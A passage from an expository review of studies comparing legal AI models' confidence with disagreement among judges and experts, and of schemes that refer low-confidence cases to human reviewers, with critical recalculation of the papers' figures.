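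### Better calibration and a worse match with the votes

Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the probability the model assigned to a violation and the share of judges who voted for one. If the model assigns 0.99 and all seven judges find a violation, the distance is 0.01. If only four of the seven do, their share is 0.57 and the distance is 0.42.

LegalBERT's probabilities were too extreme, so the team corrected them with temperature scaling. This method divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two outcomes, the effect on the odds is:

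new odds = old odds ^ (1 / temperature)

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability toward 0.5 but keeps the cases ranked in the same order. The team chose a temperature of about 5.5, which gave the best calibration on the tuning cases. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.70, and 0.90 becomes 0.60.

The team also trained LegalBERT on the votes themselves. For a 6–1 vote for a violation, for example, the training target was 0.86 instead of 1. The table compares the three versions, and lower values are better throughout.

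| Measure | Version | Unanimous pairs | Split pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Original | 0.233 | 0.299 | 0.238 |
| ECE | After temperature scaling | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| ECE | Trained on vote shares | 0.220 | 0.285 | 0.223 |
| Distance from the votes | Original | 0.251 | 0.410 | 0.262 |
| Distance from the votes | After temperature scaling | 0.372 | 0.283 | 0.366 |
| Distance from the votes | Trained on vote shares | 0.247 | 0.407 | 0.258 |

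Temperature scaling almost eliminated the calibration error but moved the model further from the votes. LegalBERT is often wrong about cases on which all the judges agree, so calibrating it lowers its confidence in those cases. On a unanimous pair, the distance from the votes is 1 minus the probability of the actual outcome, and scaling increased this distance by lowering that probability from an average of 0.75 to 0.63. An ECE near zero shows that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the model may still be uncertain about different cases from the ones that divide judges.

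Scaling reduced the distance on split pairs from 0.410 to 0.283, but Xu and colleagues warn that this may only reflect more uniform probabilities. A rough calculation supports their warning. If 60% of split votes were 6–1 and the rest were evenly divided between 5–2 and 4–3, a program that gave every case a probability of 0.5 would be 0.27 from the votes on average, about as close as the scaled model.

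Training on vote shares barely changed the distance. It lowered the F1 score on split pairs from 53.7 to 46.2 in the test set but raised it slightly in the tuning cases. About 93% of the training votes were unanimous, and their targets stayed the same, so LegalBERT had few examples of disagreement to learn from. Xu and colleagues add that some questions that divided the judges before 2016 may have been settled by the time of the test cases.

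### Important cases and divided ones

Picking out important cases may not help an agency find contested ones. The Strasbourg court names a set of "key cases" each year, often on new or complex legal issues. Xu and colleagues expected the judges to be more divided on these cases but found them slightly less divided. They measured division by entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for 6–1, 0.60 for 5–2 and 0.68 for 4–3. The average was 0.48 for key cases and 0.50 for others. Legal experts suggested that the court, which picks key cases after deciding them, may prefer those the judges agreed on because they give clearer guidance.

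Averages this close to 0.5 are possible only if the comparison left out unanimous votes, because including them would have pulled both figures close to zero. The result therefore concerns how evenly judges divided when they disagreed. Judges might still disagree more often in key cases than in others.

The social and political setting seemed to matter more. Judges were slightly more divided when the defending state was an established democracy (0.51 against 0.48). The difference was larger when the complainant belonged to a vulnerable group (0.62 against 0.50), a category the court has never defined. This second result is less certain than the paper suggests, because a test statistic of 1.89 would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, not the reported 0.006.

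### French experts and unnamed articles

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower task than deciding a whole legal question, as judges do when they vote. French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it, so a lawyer who searches for the article's number will miss those decisions. The researchers collected 1,015 passages from judgments, paired each with one article, and asked whether the court had applied it. Two legal experts labelled every passage and disagreed on 339 (33%). A third expert decided the disputed ones.

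In one disputed passage, a court called the copy of a loan offer a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. One expert thought the court was applying the article. A second thought it was not, because consumer credit has its own code, and the third agreed. The best model gave the wrong answer with a score of 0.87.

That model combines classifiers trained on the internal representations of four language models, two of them with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its score is the classifiers' estimate of how likely the answer is to be yes, not a confidence level stated by a chatbot. Floro and colleagues emphasise that 45 of its 66 false positives, about two-thirds, were on disputed passages, which make up a third of the benchmark.

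A false positive can occur only where the correct answer is no. The third expert answered no to 93% of the disputed passages, so disputed passages made up 314 of the 565 where the correct answer was no. Even if disagreement had no effect on the model, about 37 of the 66 false positives would fall on disputed passages. The paper's title does not seem to reflect the full count of errors.

| | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
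|---|---|---|
| Passages | 676 | 339 |
| Correct answer was no | 251 | 314 |
| Model wrongly answered yes | 21 (8.4%) | 45 (14.3%) |
| Correct answer was yes | 425 | 25 |
| Model wrongly answered no | 161 (37.9%) | 11 (44.0%) |
| All errors | 182 (26.9%) | 56 (16.5%) |

Overall, the model made fewer errors on the disputed passages, mostly because the correct answer for nearly all of them was "no", which the model got right more often. In a fairer comparison, between passages with the same correct answer, the model did somewhat worse when the experts had disagreed. For false positives, the difference is statistically significant for this model and for seven of the nine simpler classifiers in the study, and it persists after adjusting for the length of the texts and the words they share. For missed citations, the 25 disputed passages are too few to show a difference.

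Floro and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.30 on disputed passages and 0.15 on agreed ones, and conclude that the model stays confident where it is wrong. The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation for the gap, which is that the model's scores were too high on disputed passages by more than they were too low on agreed ones. On disputed passages, the average score was about 0.37, but the third expert answered yes to only 7%, and that difference alone accounts for the ECE of 0.30. On agreed passages, the average score was 0.48 and the answer was yes for 63%, so the scores were about 0.15 too low.

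The size of the error on disputed passages also depends on which expert's labels are treated as correct. The first expert labeled 24% of these passages yes, and the second labeled 76% yes. The model's average of 0.37 lies between the two. The model appears badly overconfident only when compared with the third expert, who was stricter than both on these passages.

More important for an agency, the scores hardly moved toward the middle when the experts disagreed. About 35% of disputed passages scored between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 32% of those the experts agreed on. In a narrower band from 0.5 to 0.7, around the model's 0.61 cutoff for answering yes, the shares were 13% of disputed passages and 16% of agreed ones. Sending passages with uncertain scores to a person would have found disputed ones at about the same rate as picking at random.

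The benchmark is harder than ordinary legal research because it includes only passages for which OpenAI's o3 had answered yes. o3 was therefore wrong about every passage whose correct answer is no, and these passages are likely to be difficult for other models too.

*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) found a bigger difference in accuracy on privacy policies. Its method for labelling passages matched human labels 81.3% of the time where all three annotators had agreed and 57.7% where they had not. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen one of them matches the majority only two-thirds of the time. The study reports no confidence scores, so it can't show whether the models expressed less confidence on the disputed passages.

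### Models that can answer "hard to say"

Newer language models express more doubt where people disagree, at least when they have an easy way to do so. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, fourteen questions about the philosophy behind each of 220 opinions from 110 US Supreme Court cases. One question, for example, was whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose. For each question, the models could choose either side or answer "unknown/hard to say". Three people with legal training answered the same questions, and any two of them agreed 69% of the time.

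Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had given different answers. The models did this even though their instructions limited that option to cases where the evidence was missing or balanced. Seven of the ten models also chose it more often than the annotators did.

The study's design partly produces this pattern. With three possible answers, three annotators can all differ only if one of them chose "hard to say". The models' output may therefore reflect the same lack of relevant text that led that annotator to choose it. An opinion about a tax deadline, for example, might contain nothing on whether the meaning of the Constitution changes over time, so the uncertainty would come from missing evidence rather than a dispute between two readings. A cleaner test would use only questions on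 which every annotator picked a side, and compare unanimous answers with split ones.

The task also differs from judging a case because the models were describing reasoning a judge had already written. A model could classify an opinion's philosophy as ambiguous and still express high confidence about who should have won.

Similar evidence on stated confidence comes from outside law. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared how confident three small commercial models were when scoring educational assessments with how much human raters agreed with each other.

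| Model | Average confidence, raters unanimous | Average confidence, raters split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |

All three models were less confident when the raters had split, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. Relative to the spread of each model's scores, Claude Haiku's drop was more than twice as large as Gemini Lite's. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen unanimous item would have higher confidence than a split one about 79% of the time for Claude Haiku and 65% for Gemini Lite. A shared threshold would not work, because referring every item below 0.9 would catch few of Gemini Lite's split items and most of GPT Nano's unanimous ones.

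This may not hold for legal decisions, because a model may have learned the result in training. In another part of their study, Zheng and colleagues gave the models only the facts of each Supreme Court case and the legal question. All 110 cases had a dissent, but the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. The researchers attribute this mostly to recall of the decisions. In the experiment with 500 disguised split appeals, however, models did about as well as chance. A model that recalls the result of a 5–4 case can be confident in its answer even if the law is unclear. Tests on well-known cases may therefore miss a drop in confidence that would appear on new ones.

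### Uncertain outcomes in civil lawsuits

Another approach uses a model's uncertainty to measure how difficult a case is. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Most earlier work on case difficulty studied appeals, while these are ordinary lawsuits, including many that settled. At each filing, a model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record at the time. A language model extracted information from the documents, but the forecasts came from decision trees, a standard method for tabular data.

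Lera and colleagues define a hard case as one with high entropy in the model's probabilities for a win, a loss and a settlement. The entropy is 0 if one outcome has a probability of 100% and 1.10 if all three are equally likely. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. Forecasts with a probability above 90% were right 97% of the time for wins and 95% of the time for losses, but only about one filing in twenty had such a forecast.

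More information did little to improve forecasts in the hard cases. The researchers compared the full model with a simpler one that lacked details of the facts, similar earlier cases, the judge and the law firms. When the two models disagreed about an easy case, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the hardest group, the simpler model was right slightly more often. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case went on. Among cases of the same length, their average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from the first filings to the last.

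This would be expected if the law left some disputes open, because no amount of detail about the facts would then settle them. It would also be expected if the deciding information never reached the court file, such as a private settlement offer or the fact that a witness was unconvincing. Lera and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

A more basic problem is that the study has no separate measure of legal difficulty, such as ratings by judges, to compare with the model's uncertainty. An uncertain forecast therefore counts as a hard case by definition. Suppose a borrower plainly owes a debt, and the lender will either win in court or accept a settlement. If both outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, although no lawyer would doubt the law. In another lawsuit, the model may be almost certain that the plaintiff will win because the defendant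 never replied, even though the defendant had an arguable defence.

Lera and colleagues found that state court cases and cases against individuals were easier to predict than federal cases and cases against companies. They also point out that routine state cases often set large corporate plaintiffs against people without lawyers. An agency or court that treated every predictable case as legally easy could give the least attention to people who never had a chance to make their argument.

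The outcome labels are also somewhat uncertain. Many parties settle privately and then drop the case, and the study counts those dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. Settlements make up 34% of its outcomes, while an earlier study of two federal districts estimated a settlement rate of about two-thirds.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

The studies of judges' votes and experts' labels are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's ignorance from the disagreement it predicts among experts. Lail estimates these two parts of total uncertainty by treating a model's prediction as a certain number of expert votes. The method learns this number, called trust, by comparing earlier predictions with experts' existing labels. It then adds any real votes on the new item.

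For example, a model gives each side of an appeal a 50% chance, and past results show that its predictions are worth about two votes as evidence. No judges have voted on the question, so the evidence totals two votes. In a second appeal, the model makes the same prediction, but 38 judges have already split 19 to 19 on the same question, which brings the total to 40 votes. In both appeals, the best estimate is an even split and the total uncertainty is one bit. In the first, about 0.28 bits of this is ignorance, because the judges might turn out to be nearly unanimous either way. In the second, only about 0.02 bits is ignorance, and almost all the uncertainty is expected disagreement.

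Lail checked the method with the weighted dice described earlier. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the model's actual error and only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the dice. The estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with that unpredictability and −0.12 with the error. With more rolls of each die, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of disagreement barely changed and stayed close to the true value.

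Much of LegalBERT's uncertainty about the Strasbourg cases came from its own lack of knowledge rather than from disagreement among the judges. After scaling, the model was well calibrated, but it gave the actual outcome an average probability of only 0.63 in cases the judges had decided unanimously. This would explain why better calibration moved its probabilities further from the split in the judges' votes.

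The French classifiers learned from one final answer for each passage, so their training did not reward middling scores when experts disagreed. A perfect classifier might have been very confident on the disputed passages, because the third expert nearly always answered no. Keeping every expert's answer, instead of only the final one, helps if a developer wants a model's confidence to fall on contested questions. The Strasbourg team did this but gained little, probably because so few of the votes were split.

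The models in Zheng's study could choose an option that expressed doubt, and they were given a document to read, so they needed less outside knowledge. Their doubt matched human disagreement more closely, although the option did not distinguish missing evidence from evenly balanced evidence.

A model may also lack information about the same laws that judges disagree on. A new statute is missing from older training data, and judges have not yet settled on how to interpret it. Low confidence could then seem to indicate disagreement among judges when it only indicates that the statute is new. If the model were updated with the statute's text, its confidence might rise even though judges still disagreed about what the statute meant.

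Lail's method needs many expert votes, which are hard to get in law because a court usually decides a case once, with one panel. In Lail's other test, each sentence pair had 100 labels, but the method still did not clearly beat a simple count of existing labels, because the model was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs. Lail knows of no public dataset that has both many labels and items that vary in how familiar they are to the model.

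Zheng's study suggests another way to estimate disagreement. The researchers gave the models a profile of a justice's legal philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions, without the justice's name. With the profile, accuracy rose from 9% to 41% for justices who wrote dissents but fell from 91% to 83% for those who wrote majority opinions. A court could give a model the profile of each judge who might hear a case and count how many it predicts would decide each way. The researchers did not compare such a count with real votes, and the models' average accuracy of 62% is too low to rely on, since guessing gives 50%.

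### Whether dissent is a fair measure of difficulty

All the comparisons with court votes assume that a dissent marks a hard question. Suttle and Lillis reason that appeal judges are competent lawyers who presumably try to find the best answer, so a dissent means that competent experts reached different conclusions on the same question. Ratings of case difficulty by judges and laypeople have also been good predictors of how the votes divided. Dissents are practical to use because courts publish them, so researchers do not have to pay experts to read thousands of files.

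A unanimous vote is imperfect evidence that a case was easy, because judges sometimes disagree with the majority without saying so. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) call this "dissent aversion" in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*. They found that dissents in the US courts of appeals were less common where judges had more cases to decide, and more common where a circuit's judges were more ideologically diverse. The same case could therefore produce a dissent in one court and a unanimous judgment in a busier one.

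Small panels also hide disagreement, even if every judge votes sincerely. If 20% of the judges who could hear a case would side against the rest, a panel of three drawn at random would still be unanimous 52% of the time, and a panel of seven 21% of the time. Many of the unanimous cases in a study may therefore be ones that other judges would disagree about. This makes the unanimous and divided cases more alike, so such studies probably understate how much a model's performance differs between easy and hard cases.

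A dissent can also reflect the judge more than the case. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that, when the Strasbourg court finds a violation, the judge from the defending state dissents more often than the others. If that judge would have dissented on almost any facts, a 6–1 vote is poor evidence of how hard the case was. Since single dissents are common at that court, it would be useful to repeat the comparison using only cases in which at least two judges dissented.

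Judges' decisions may vary for reasons unrelated to law. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Such variation would make a case look contested even if the law was clear. The cause of the disagreement may not matter much to a claimant, because the result still depends on who hears the case. But an agency trying to identify which questions need careful legal judgment would want to exclude disagreement unrelated to law.

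The cases that reach an appeal court are also a selected group. Judges tend to say that only a small minority of their cases are hard, while economic models predict that easy cases settle, leaving mostly hard ones in court. Lera and colleagues cite an analysis by Fischman showing that dissent rates can't resolve this disagreement, because they don't show what share of appeals is easy. Dissent rates are even less informative about claims at a benefits office, most of which are never appealed.

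*Generative Gap Filling* reports that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families and received differently worded prompts. Replacing the judges with a panel of models would therefore make many questions look more settled than they are.

An agency in which one person decides each claim has no dissents to count, but it could have several adjudicators independently decide the same sample of files and compare their disagreements with a model's confidence. Two or three readers per file would be enough to find many contested files, since the French study had only two first readers and they disagreed on a third of the passages. More readers would be needed to tell a question that divides adjudicators evenly from one on which a single reader takes an unusual view.

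## Retrospective trials of sending uncertain cases to human judges

Researchers can test the referral of uncertain cases on disputes that a court has already decided. They hide the outcomes, let a model decide every case in which its confidence passes a threshold, and compare its decisions with the court's. The remaining cases count as referred to a person, although nobody reads them. Such trials can show how many cases a model might decide at a given error rate, but an agency first has to choose the threshold.

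### Setting the threshold from costs

The threshold follows from the cost of a human review, *R*, and the cost of a wrong decision, *E*. If a model's confidence *c* is calibrated, the model is wrong with probability 1 − *c*, so letting it decide costs (1 − *c*) × *E* on average. The machine should decide only if this is less than the cost of a review, which means

*c* > 1 − *R* / *E*

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold below which a case goes to a human judge. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the general form, and Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, derives it for legal cases. If a wrong decision is considered 20 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If it is considered five times as bad, the threshold is 0.80.

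The rule becomes expensive when confidence is inflated. If the model's confidence is 0.95 in each of 100 cases, the agency expects five errors. These would cost as much as reviewing all 100 cases, so the agency expects to break even by accepting the model's answers. But if the model is right in only 80% of the cases, it makes 20 errors, which cost as much as 400 reviews. The agency then loses the price of 300 reviews by trusting the score.

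Because reviewers also make mistakes, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds their error rate to the calculation. If that rate is *h*, a referral costs *R* + *h* × *E*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/*E* − *h*. If reviewers err in 5% of cases, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90. The agency would have to measure *h* on the cases the model refers, because people probably find many of those harder than average.

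One error may also cost more than the other. If wrongly denying a benefit costs as much as 20 reviews and wrongly granting one costs as much as four, the machine needs a confidence of 0.95 to deny a claim but only 0.75 to grant it.

### Eighty configurations on Strasbourg cases

Santosh and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of selective prediction on legal text. They used about 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, training models on cases from 2001 to 2016 and testing them on 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019. In one task, the models predicted from the facts of a case which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court had found violated. In an easier version, the models were also given the articles the complainant had invoked. In a third task, they predicted from the facts which articles the complainant had invoked.

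For each task, the team combined five language models, four training methods and four measures of confidence into 80 configurations. The models, which include LegalBERT, are small classifiers of the same type.

The simplest measure of confidence was the probability the model gave its answer. The other three relied on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. The researchers ran each case several times with different parts switched off and compared the results. If the runs give violation probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the average is 0.7 and the wide spread is a sign of doubt. On all three tasks, the dropout measures were better than the plain probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they need many runs per case. They also need access to the network itself, so a court could not use them on a chatbot it reaches through a website.

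The largest model, LexLM-Large, was the most accurate. Its confidence was also the most useful when it identified allegations, but not on the two harder tasks, where Santosh and colleagues call it overconfident. Their three measures assess how well confidence ranks answers, not calibration, so "overconfident" here means that too many wrong answers ranked above right ones. An agency would still have to check calibration before applying the cost rule.

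Training on the court's own judgments seemed to make a model's confidence less reliable. A model whose general training included American and Indian law but no Strasbourg cases was the least accurate of the five, but its confidence was the best among the smaller legal models at separating right answers from wrong ones. LegalBERT, whose training had the largest share of Strasbourg text, was the worst of that group at this. The researchers suspect that models pick up accidental patterns in the court's writing and rely on them too heavily. The comparison can't establish the cause, because it used ready-made models that also differ in other ways.

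The team added a training penalty that applied whenever a model was more confident about a case it got wrong than about one it got right. This improved the ranking on every task with little or no loss of accuracy. Penalizing the expected calibration error directly made both accuracy and ranking worse.

*BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) also used dropout to find unreliable predictions of legal judgments. It reports that an automated procedure for scrutinising those predictions raised accuracy by up to 27%, the best of several results. This does not show what a lawyer would have done with the same cases.

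Both kinds of experiment may be easier than real triage. Santosh and colleagues note that the court often finalises its statement of the facts after it knows the outcome, so the wording can reveal the result. A registry sorting new complaints would have only the parties' accounts. The team also reports averages over all thresholds, so an agency can't tell how many cases the models could decide at an error rate of, say, 5%. They say they do not advocate using such models in courts.

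### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose an agency has 99 decided claims that it did not use to train its model and wants a 90% guarantee.

1. For each past claim, it takes the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome and subtracts it from 1. A claim that the agency granted, and to which the model gave a 0.80 chance of success, scores 0.20. High scores mark the claims that surprised the model.
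2. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, the 90th lowest. Say this score is 0.65.
3. For a new claim, it tests each possible outcome and keeps those that would score 0.65 or less, which are the outcomes with a probability of at least 0.35.
4. If only one outcome remains, the machine decides. If both remain, a person does.

If a new claim has a 0.80 chance of success, the rule leaves "grant" as the only outcome, and the machine grants the claim. If the chance is 0.55, the rule leaves both outcomes, and the claim goes to an adjudicator. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the same rule to decide whether to accept a model's answer or pass the case to an expert.

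The guarantee holds if the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the right outcome passes the test. An overconfident model produces more surprises, which raises the cutoff, so more claims keep both outcomes.

The 90% guarantee applies to all claims, including those that go to a person. A set with both outcomes always contains the right one, so every miss falls on a claim that the machine decides. Suppose 60 of 100 claims keep both outcomes and 40 keep one. The guarantee allows ten misses, so the machine could be wrong on 25% of the 40 claims it decides.

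A very accurate model can also produce an empty set of outcomes. With a cutoff of 0.30, an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.70 to be included, and neither side of a 55–45 claim reaches that. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* treats an empty set as a reason to abstain. Saka instead adds the likelier outcome, so the machine decides a case in which the model gave the two sides similar probabilities.

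### Language models and word counts on 200 cases

Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested conformal prediction on the same court's judgments. The question was whether the court had found at least one violation. Saka drew 200 cases, half with a violation and half without, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each give a probability for the whole case and one for every paragraph of the facts. For comparison, a much simpler program, trained on 9,000 earlier cases, scored paragraphs by the words they contained.

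The language models had no advantage in ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.83 and GPT-5.5 had 0.85, while the average of the word-based scores had 0.84. With 200 cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. The language models' expected calibration errors were 0.16 and 0.21. The word-based program could draw on 9,000 outcomes from the same court, and it may have benefited from wording that reveals the result. The language models may have read some of the judgments in training, so their scores on new cases could be lower.

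Claude's confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 but was not usable for strict sorting. If Claude decided only the cases it was most confident about, it could decide just four of the 200 (2%) with at least 95% accuracy. The word-based program, with its scores merged and rescaled, could decide 42% at that accuracy, but Saka rescaled the scores on the test cases themselves, so that figure is probably too high.

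The paper was originally meant to test a proposal to merge the paragraph scores using several formulas for combining evidence. One of them, Dempster–Shafer fusion, was little better than chance at ranking (AUROC 0.54) and was wrong in about three-quarters of the cases it decided. Saka removed it and compared the remaining formulas with the plain models at a 90% conformal target. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures for errors and decisions.

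| System | Cases the machine decided | Would-be errors sent to a person | Error rate among machine decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 50.6% | 68.5% | about 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with formulas | 21.5% | 86.6% | about 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59.3% | 67.8% | about 12% |
| GPT-5.5 with formulas | 21.6% | 87.2% | about 20% |
| Word-based program with formulas | 59.4% | 62.1% | about 16% |

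Saka calls the versions with formulas safer because they wrongly decided 4% to 5% of all cases, compared with about 7% for the plain models. But they decided less than half as many cases, and a larger share of their decisions was wrong, so a complainant whose case was decided by a model was more likely to get a correct decision from a plain one.

### The tuned system on 1,000 cases

The paper's main result comes from a tuned version, which rescales the merged score, sets a separate threshold for each outcome, and decides as many cases as it can while keeping a statistical upper limit on its error rate below 5%. Saka tested it 200 times on 1,000 cases, each time setting the thresholds on a random half and checking them on the other half. On average, the system decided 14% of the cases and was right in 96.8% of those.

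The table converts these averages into counts for 1,000 cases. The last column applies the cost rule, assuming that an error costs as much as 20 reviews and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Approach | Decided by machine | Wrong | Sent to a person | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tuned system | 140 | 4 or 5 | 860 | about 950 |
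| Untuned conformal system | 291 | about 40 | 709 | about 1,500 |
| Always answer "violation" | 1,000 | 102 | 0 | 2,040 |

At this cost per error, the tuned system saves about 5% of the cost of having people decide every case, excluding the price of the system itself. The untuned system costs more than it saves.

The accuracy of 96.8% is less impressive than it sounds because the court had found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases. Answering "violation" in 140 cases picked at random would produce about 14 errors. The tuned system made four or five in the 140 it decided, an improvement that came from choosing the right cases. But the reported share of errors caught implies that it would have made roughly 130 errors if it had decided all 1,000 cases, compared with 102 for always answering "violation". It would have been right in about six in seven of the cases it sent to a person.

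This test doesn't seem to have used a language model. Claude and GPT-5.5 scored only the 200 balanced cases, and according to the paper, the word-based program handled the full set. The result is therefore evidence that a court could sort some cases with word counts and careful thresholds. It is still unclear whether a large language model would let the court sort more.

The limit on errors also failed for the rarer outcome, cases without a violation. The error rate should exceed the limit in no more than 5% of the random splits. It did so in 1.5% of them for violations, but in 46% for cases without a violation. Saka reports this and attributes it to the small number of such cases. Half of the test set should contain about 51 of them, although the paper says about 75. Even if a system made no errors, 51 cases would be too few to certify a limit of 5%, because the usual 95% upper limit on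 its error rate would be 5.7%. Certifying 5% takes at least 59 cases without an error.

For a court, the rarer outcome matters at least as much as the common one, because wrongly finding a violation is an error against the state. An agency that grants most claims would face the same problem, because it would have fewer past examples of denials than of grants, and wrong denials do the most harm.

A limit on the average error rate also differs from the threshold in the cost rule, which applies to each case separately. A batch in which half of the cases have a 0.99 chance of being right and half have a 0.92 chance is expected to be 95.5% accurate, which meets the limit. But if one error is as bad as 20 reviews, the second half should still go to a person, because each of those cases has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong.

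Saka used AI to draft part of the paper, and the reference list credits the study by Santosh and colleagues to other authors, which is relevant to how far to trust the paper.

### New cases and changed law

Conformal guarantees require old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, nothing about them would reveal which were new. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* states this condition for its own method. Saka's test satisfies it by design, because both halves of every random split come from the same years. A court, however, would have to set its thresholds on past cases and apply them to later ones. The 1,000 test cases run from 2017 to 2019, so it would be easy to repeat the test with thresholds set on the earlier cases and checked on the later ones.

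A change in the law can immediately break the condition. Suppose a legislature extends the deadline for benefit appeals from 30 to 60 days. The model still confidently rejects appeals filed on day 45, and the stored cases support this because rejection was correct in all of them. The agency finds out only when enough people have challenged the rejections. Unfamiliar kinds of cases can cause a similar problem. A cutoff based on claims from factory workers and shop assistants may not be reliable for the first claims from delivery riders who work through an app.

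Even a change in the mix of outcomes can worsen calibration. The formulas that Saka tested started from the court's usual violation rate of about 90%, but only half of the 200 balanced cases had a violation. The formulas raised the expected calibration error for Claude's scores from 0.16 to 0.46. In one of these cases, a father had lost a paternity suit because he filed it too late, and the court found a violation. Claude gave the case's nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, all leaning toward a violation. But the main formula treated any score below 0.90 as evidence against a violation, and it produced a probability of 0.12. A simple average of the nine scores gave 0.79.

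Automation can also reduce the evidence available for setting its thresholds. Once a machine decides the easy claims, staff decide only the referred ones, which are no longer typical of the whole docket. To update its thresholds, an agency therefore has to keep sending staff a random sample of the machine's cases, and pay for those reviews even though the machine's confidence is high.

### What reviewers do with a referred case

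Retrospective trials count every referred case as correctly decided. If reviewers were wrong in 10% of the 860 cases that the tuned system refers, they would make 86 errors, nearly 20 times as many as the system itself. How reviewers handle referred cases therefore affects the total number of errors more than small improvements in the model.

The most careful experiment on deferring cases to humans comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 American clinicians treat patients described in short case files. All the patients had acute breathing failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or several of these at once. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the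 system replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

On the conditions that the model got wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. When they saw the wrong predictions, this fell to 50%. Hiding the predictions partly reversed the drop. But clinicians who were told that the model was deferring withheld needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. This happened even though they had all ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

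The experiment gave deferral nearly ideal conditions, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would also show some wrong predictions and hide more of the right ones. On the other hand, the three patients without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change.

A benefits adjudicator might react similarly. If a file arrives with a note that the system could not approve it, the adjudicator may count the note against the claimant and deny a valid claim. Nobody has shown this for benefits decisions, but an agency could test it cheaply by attaching the note to a random half of its referred files and comparing the outcomes.

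It may be better not to show human judges the model's own answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of them. Depending on the photograph, participants learned that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither. They did best when told only that the model had deferred. The team had chosen the photographs to balance right and wrong predictions, so the predictions were about as accurate as chance. That is an extreme case, but a model's answers on referred cases will usually be its least reliable ones.

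Other ways of showing doubt have mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which displayed confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, as intended. Hedged wording, by contrast, made people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

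Saka recommends showing reviewers the set of outcomes that conformal prediction leaves open, and cites a randomised experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which such sets improved people's accuracy. This can't help when a case has only two possible outcomes, because every referred case then has the same set, "violation or no violation". It could help with a question that has many possible answers, such as which of 14 articles a state has breached, if the set narrows them to two or three.

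The clinicians and photograph reviewers were not deciding legal disputes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, warns that judges may err by distrusting a system's recommendations or by relying on them too much. The error rate in the cost rule therefore depends on the reviewers and the wording of the referral as well as the difficulty of the case.

### Courts and arbitrators that use AI

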